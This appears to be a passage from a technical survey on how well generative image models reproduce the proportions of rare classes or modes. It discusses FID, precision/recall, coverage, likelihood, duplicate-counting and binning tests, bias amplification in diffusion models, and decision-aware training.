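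Stacked MNIST has equally weighted classes, so it can't show how a model treats rare ones. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* mixed 300 images of the handwritten digit 1 into 60,000 pictures of clothing, which gives the 1s a weight of 0.5 per cent. A single GAN trained on this mixture could produce images close to a 1, but that resemblance doesn't show how often it produced them.

An undated post on the personal blog kvfrans tests generative models on six images of digits with unequal weights. Four are equally common, one is half as common and one a quarter as common, so the rarest has a weight of about 5 per cent. A variational autoencoder matched the frequencies best. A diffusion model produced all six images but with less accurate frequencies, and a GAN produced only twos in one run and only zeros in another. The networks were tiny, so the ranking may not hold for larger ones.

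### What the Fréchet distance measures

For real photographs, the usual score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). One passes real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, fits one Gaussian to each set of features, and computes

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where μ and Σ are the means and covariances of the real and generated features. In one dimension this is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations, so it is easy to compute for the running example, taking the data themselves as the features.

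| What the model produces | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 |
| Smaller component dropped | 13.8 |
| Equal shares | 10.0 |
| One sample in twenty between | 0.02 |
| One wide Gaussian, centre 3, standard deviation 4.1 | 0 |

The wide Gaussian gets a perfect score because it has the same mean and variance as the data, although 29 per cent of its samples fall in the gap. The distance reacts to wrong weights, but only weakly when the component is rare. If the smaller component had a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.2, dropping it would give a distance of 0.18 instead of 13.8. Dennehy and colleagues note more generally that FID may not test for multimodality, and propose also checking how well a model recovers known parameters.

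Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, tested FID on CIFAR-10 by taking five of the ten classes as the real data and comparing them with sets that contained the first one to ten classes. FID fell until all five real classes were included and then rose. Sets with one class too few or one too many had similar scores, so FID does not distinguish dropping a class from adding one. They also found two GANs trained on MNIST that both had an FID of 49, although one made clean images of only some digits and the other made poor images of all of them.

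FID's response to missing classes also depends on the dataset. *Improving the Evaluation of Generative Models with Fuzzy Logic* (2020) replaced real classes with unseen ones, one at a time. FID rose almost linearly on clothing pictures and on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it stopped rising after three classes were replaced.

FID can also respond to the proportions of the wrong groups. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) resampled generated faces so that Inception's most probable labels occurred together as often as they do for real faces. This lowered FID substantially but hardly changed the same distance computed with features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. ImageNet's labels are mostly objects and animals, so a model can improve its FID on faces by matching groups that have little to do with the kinds of face in the data. *Fréchet Wavelet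 Distance* (2023) reports that FID ranks a diffusion model above the GAN StyleSwin on celebrity faces because the diffusion model's label histogram is closer to that of the real images, although the paper judges StyleSwin's images to be better.

FID is still the most widely reported score, as *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) notes, and that paper gives precision and recall alongside it.

### Precision, recall and likelihood

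Sajjadi and colleagues define precision and recall through a shared part. A model Q has precision α at recall β with respect to the data P if one can write

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P, Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q

for some common distribution μ. The remainder ν_P is what the model misses, and ν_Q is what it adds. For distributions over a finite set of classes or clusters, the best attainable pairs lie on the curve

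α(λ) = Σ_k min(λπ_k, w_k), β(λ) = α(λ)/λ

as λ runs from 0 to infinity. At λ = 1 both equal one minus the total variation distance, which is 0.8 for the model that drops the smaller component of the running example and 0.7 for the one with equal shares.

The rest of the curve separates the two errors. The model that drops a component reaches a precision of 1 at a recall of 0.8, and its recall never goes higher. The model with equal shares reaches a recall of 1 at a precision of 0.625, and a precision of 1 at a recall of 0.4. To apply this to images, Sajjadi and colleagues group the Inception features of real and generated images into 20 clusters and compare the clusters' shares. Errors in the proportions inside a cluster therefore don't affect the result.

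Most papers now report precision and recall, a simpler pair of numbers based on the neighbourhoods described in the section on GANs. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) introduced this pair and tested it on ten Gaussians in a plane, five of them in the real data. When a generator covered only some of the five, recall equalled the fraction it covered.

This works when each component is either fully present or absent. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) added a test in which a model thins out all components but one at the same time, and another in which it drops them in turn. Real models that reweight their components are more like the first case. In *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021), a simulated generator of handwritten digits gradually lost nine of the ten digits. FID rose throughout, but standard precision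 and recall did not change until the nine digits had vanished. *TopP&R* (2023) found the same for recall on seven Gaussians in 64 dimensions. This happens because sparse samples have large neighbourhoods, as described for the grid.

The 2020 paper proposed coverage instead, the measure from the 2026 grid test. Each real point's neighbourhood reaches as far as its k-th nearest real neighbour. With equally many real and generated samples, and a component that gets r times its proper share, the probability that a real point there is covered is about

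1 − (1 + r)^(−k)

For k = 5, coverage is 0.97 when a component has its correct share, 0.87 at half that share and 0.38 at a tenth. Coverage therefore falls only slowly as a component's share shrinks, and *TopP&R* reports the same pattern. In the running example, it would fall from 0.97 to 0.93 if the model gave the components equal shares, and to 0.79 if it dropped the component.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such metrics using simple checks with fixed pass criteria. The table shows how the two most common diversity metrics did on Gaussian mixtures, judged by whether each behaved as a diversity metric should.

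| What the imitation does | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Drops components one at a time | Pass | Pass |
| Thins out all components but one together | Fail | Pass |
| Adds missing components, then invents new ones | Pass | Fail |
| Covers two components with one wide one | Fail | Fail |

*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) disputes the third criterion because, if the total number of samples is fixed, invented components take samples away from the real ones, so a coverage metric should fall. No metric passed every check, and Räisä and colleagues conclude that none can establish that a model is good in absolute terms.

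Likelihood behaves in the opposite way on a mixture, since it severely penalises a truly missing component. On images, however, the penalty for a nearly missing component is too small to see in the units that papers use. They report negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension, which divides it by the number of pixel values, 3,072 for a small colour image. Learning weights of 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0.8 and 0.2 raises the negative log-likelihood by 0.193 in natural-log units, or 0.00009 bits per dimension. Giving the smaller component a weight of one in a million raises it by about 0.001 bits per dimension. Papers often round to two decimals, so neither error would show. Sajjadi and colleagues also cite evidence that a model can have high likelihood and poor images, or the reverse, and a GAN has no tractable likelihood.

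### Counting duplicates and comparing bins

Some tests work without labels or a classifier. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017), by Arora and Zhang, uses the birthday paradox: among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, although there are 365 days. If a generator can produce N equally likely images, a batch of s samples contains a duplicate with probability of about

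1 − e^(−s²/2N)

so duplicates become likely once s is around √N. One draws a batch, has a computer flag the most similar pairs, looks at those pairs for duplicates, and repeats. If batches of size s often contain duplicates, the generator probably has about s² distinct outputs. According to the survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), batches of about 400 were enough for a GAN trained on the CelebA faces, which suggests 160,000 distinct images. The training set has 200,000.

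Lin and colleagues ran this test on CelebA with batches of 1,024, and three people decided by majority vote what counted as a duplicate. With the largest discriminator, a DCGAN produced duplicates in 65 per cent of batches and its packed version in 17 per cent. The formula then gives about 500,000 distinct images for the DCGAN and 2.8 million for the packed version. Both estimates are rough because each rests on about 20 batches.

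Arora and Zhang point out that unequal probabilities also cause duplicates. A generator that produces one particular image a tenth of the time will repeat it within 20 samples more often than not, however many other images it can make. They consider this a failure worth detecting too. But their test does not measure class proportions, so a model that generated only images of the digit 1, each slightly different, could easily pass.

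The binning test of Richardson and Weiss, which the 2018 survey also describes, compares proportions. It clusters the training images into bins, assigns each generated image to the bin with the nearest centre, and counts the bins whose shares differ significantly between the two sets. This is the nearest-centre assignment used in synthetic tests, except that the centres are learned from the data instead of known in advance.

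With 100 equal bins and 10,000 images in each set, the difference between two measured shares has a standard error of 0.0014, so the test flags a bin when its share is off by about 28 per cent or more. A perfect model would have about five bins flagged by chance. Bins need not match classes, however. If a class of weight 0.001 sits inside a bin of weight 0.01, dropping the class lowers the bin's share by only a tenth, which the test would usually miss.

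### Shifted proportions in image models

When the training images have labels, one can directly measure the share of generated images in each labelled group. Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, trained diffusion models on CelebA, where 41.68 per cent of the people are men, and generated 10,000 images from each model. The models differ in their number of encoding blocks, the stages in which the network compresses the image.

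| Encoding blocks | Share of men | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.33% | 22.91 |
| 2, with more parameters | 40.85% | 23.26 |
| 3 | 39.18% | 23.17 |
| 4 | 37.22% | 25.65 |
| 5 | 30.36% | 28.03 |
| 6 | 28.85% | 29.12 |

The standard error of each share is about half a percentage point, so the shift in the deepest model is real, and nearly a third of the men are missing from its samples. The wide two-block model has about as many parameters as the six-block one, so depth is a more likely cause than size. The diversity score, the average perceptual difference between generated images, rose as the proportions got worse. Hakemi and colleagues found the same pattern on mixtures of handwritten sixes and nines with weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1.

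They attribute the shift to deeper networks smoothing the learned landscape until neighbouring minima merge, with a merged minimum mostly producing samples from the majority class. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it separately from other effects of depth.

They did not report results for blond men, who make up 0.86 per cent of the data, saying this would take millions of samples. By the earlier rule, about 12,000 samples would give a standard error of a tenth of the weight. Their 10,000 images should have contained about 86 blond men, give or take 9, which is enough to detect the loss of a third. The harder requirement is a classifier with an error rate well below one per cent.

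Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, kept the trained model fixed and varied the sampler. In one of their datasets, Biased MNIST, each digit class has its own background colour, except in a known share of images (10 per cent in one version). The generated images broke this colour rule more often than the training images did when the sampler took few steps, and less often when it took many.

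Stronger classifier-free guidance also increased the bias. The three-Gaussian example from the section on sampling suggests why. If most ones have a green background, a zero on green lies close to the ones, and guidance pushes samples for the class zero away from the other classes.

Adding fresh noise during sampling changed the bias only at noise levels between about 5 and 40, which is close to where the decision should happen according to the theory of commitment. On a 32-by-32 image with values from −1 to 1, a plain red and a plain green background are about 90 apart. Each centre is therefore about one standard deviation of the noise from the midpoint at a noise level of 45, and three at a level of 15.

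Roos and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and used an image-reading model to classify each person as male or not. As the number of steps grew, the minority share fell from 5.1 to 1.3 per cent. An image-quality score stopped improving well before the proportions stopped changing, so someone tuning for quality alone would not notice the drift.

This shift is in the opposite direction from the one in the Gaussian calculation, where taking a few large steps overweights the larger component, and from the one Raya and Ambrogioni found on celebrity faces. Roos and colleagues suggest that errors in the early steps push samples off the usual paths into rarer regions, and that later steps then clean up those samples. The mixture correctly predicts that the number of steps changes the proportions, and at which noise levels, but it predicts the wrong direction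 for this model.

Nobody knows the true share for the lawyers, either. Roos and colleagues warn that many reports of bias amplification compare a model with real-world statistics instead of its training data. They cite Seshadri and colleagues, who found that much of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion arises because the model was trained on detailed captions but tested with short, gender-neutral prompts. Some amplification remained after they accounted for this.

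### A decision that depends on one weight

Whether a small error in mode proportions matters depends on how people use the samples. Suppose a farmer can pay 35 for frost protection or risk a loss of 100. Protection is worth buying if the probability of frost is above 0.35. If a forecasting model gives the frost mode a weight of 0.3 when the true weight is 0.4, the farmer will skip protection, at an expected cost of 40 instead of 35, even if both modes have exactly the right shape.

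Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, built a test of this kind in which the outcome follows a mixture of two Gaussians centred at 0 and 2.5. The weights vary with an input x, and the mode at 2.5 has an average weight of 0.4. A hazard begins at 1.0, between the two modes, and someone must choose a level of protection between 0 and 1. The centres and widths are fixed, so the right action depends only on the weight.

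They trained a diffusion model on 1,600 points with the energy score, a common loss for weather forecasts:

ES = E|Y − y| − ½ E|Y − Y′|

Here y is the observed outcome and Y and Y′ are independent samples from the model. The true distribution minimises the average score. Unlike score matching, the energy score depends on the mode weights no matter how little probability lies between the modes, but the penalty for wrong weights is small. For two narrow modes a distance D apart, an error of δ in the weight adds Dδ² to the average score. With D = 2.5, an error of 0.1 raises it from about 0.6 to 0.625.

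The trained models gave the costly mode too little weight on average, and one run missed it entirely. The recommended protection also failed to follow changes in the true weight. Raeth and Ludwig then added a second loss, the cost of acting on the model's forecast. As they increased its share of the total loss, the average weight of the costly mode moved towards 0.4 and the actions improved, but at high shares the weight overshot for some inputs. When they removed the energy score, the actions stayed accurate but the generated distribution degenerated to extreme values, so accurate actions do not prove that a model has learned the right distribution.

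On real data, the benefit depended on how rare the costly event was. At a Norwegian offshore wind farm, turbines shut down in very strong winds, which occurred in about 5 per cent of observations. For those winds, the added loss improved the energy score by 12 per cent and the cost of decisions by 11 per cent, but it made forecasts slightly worse at moderately strong winds. In a task about frost in Berlin, which occurred in about a quarter of observations, the cost of decisions hardly changed. Raeth and Ludwig attribute this to common events already contributing enough to the ordinary loss. The method needs a separate model for each cost function, because the costs are part of the training.

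### When a small test misleads

Räisä and colleagues anticipate the objection that tests on artificial distributions are too simple to matter, and reply that a metric that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complicated data. This argument is good when applied to metrics, since the same formula is used on both kinds of data. It is weaker when applied to generative models, because each test trains a new network, usually one far smaller than those used on photographs.

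The set-up can therefore cause a failure on a small mixture, as the plain GAN's conflicting scores on the grid showed. Covering all 25 equal components does not show whether a GAN will cover a class with a weight of 0.001, which has 50 examples in a training set of 50,000 images. Passing with one sampler does not guarantee passing with another, since Roos and colleagues got both too much and too little bias from the same trained network.

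The mixture tests are more dependable on mechanisms. The noise levels at which samples commit to a mode and the slow learning of light components both follow from the data distribution and the loss, and both also appear in experiments on images. These results suggest that a large model should be weakest on rare classes. One can test this by picking a rare labelled class, generating at least 100/π_k samples with the sampler that users will run, and comparing the class's share of those samples with its share of the training set.
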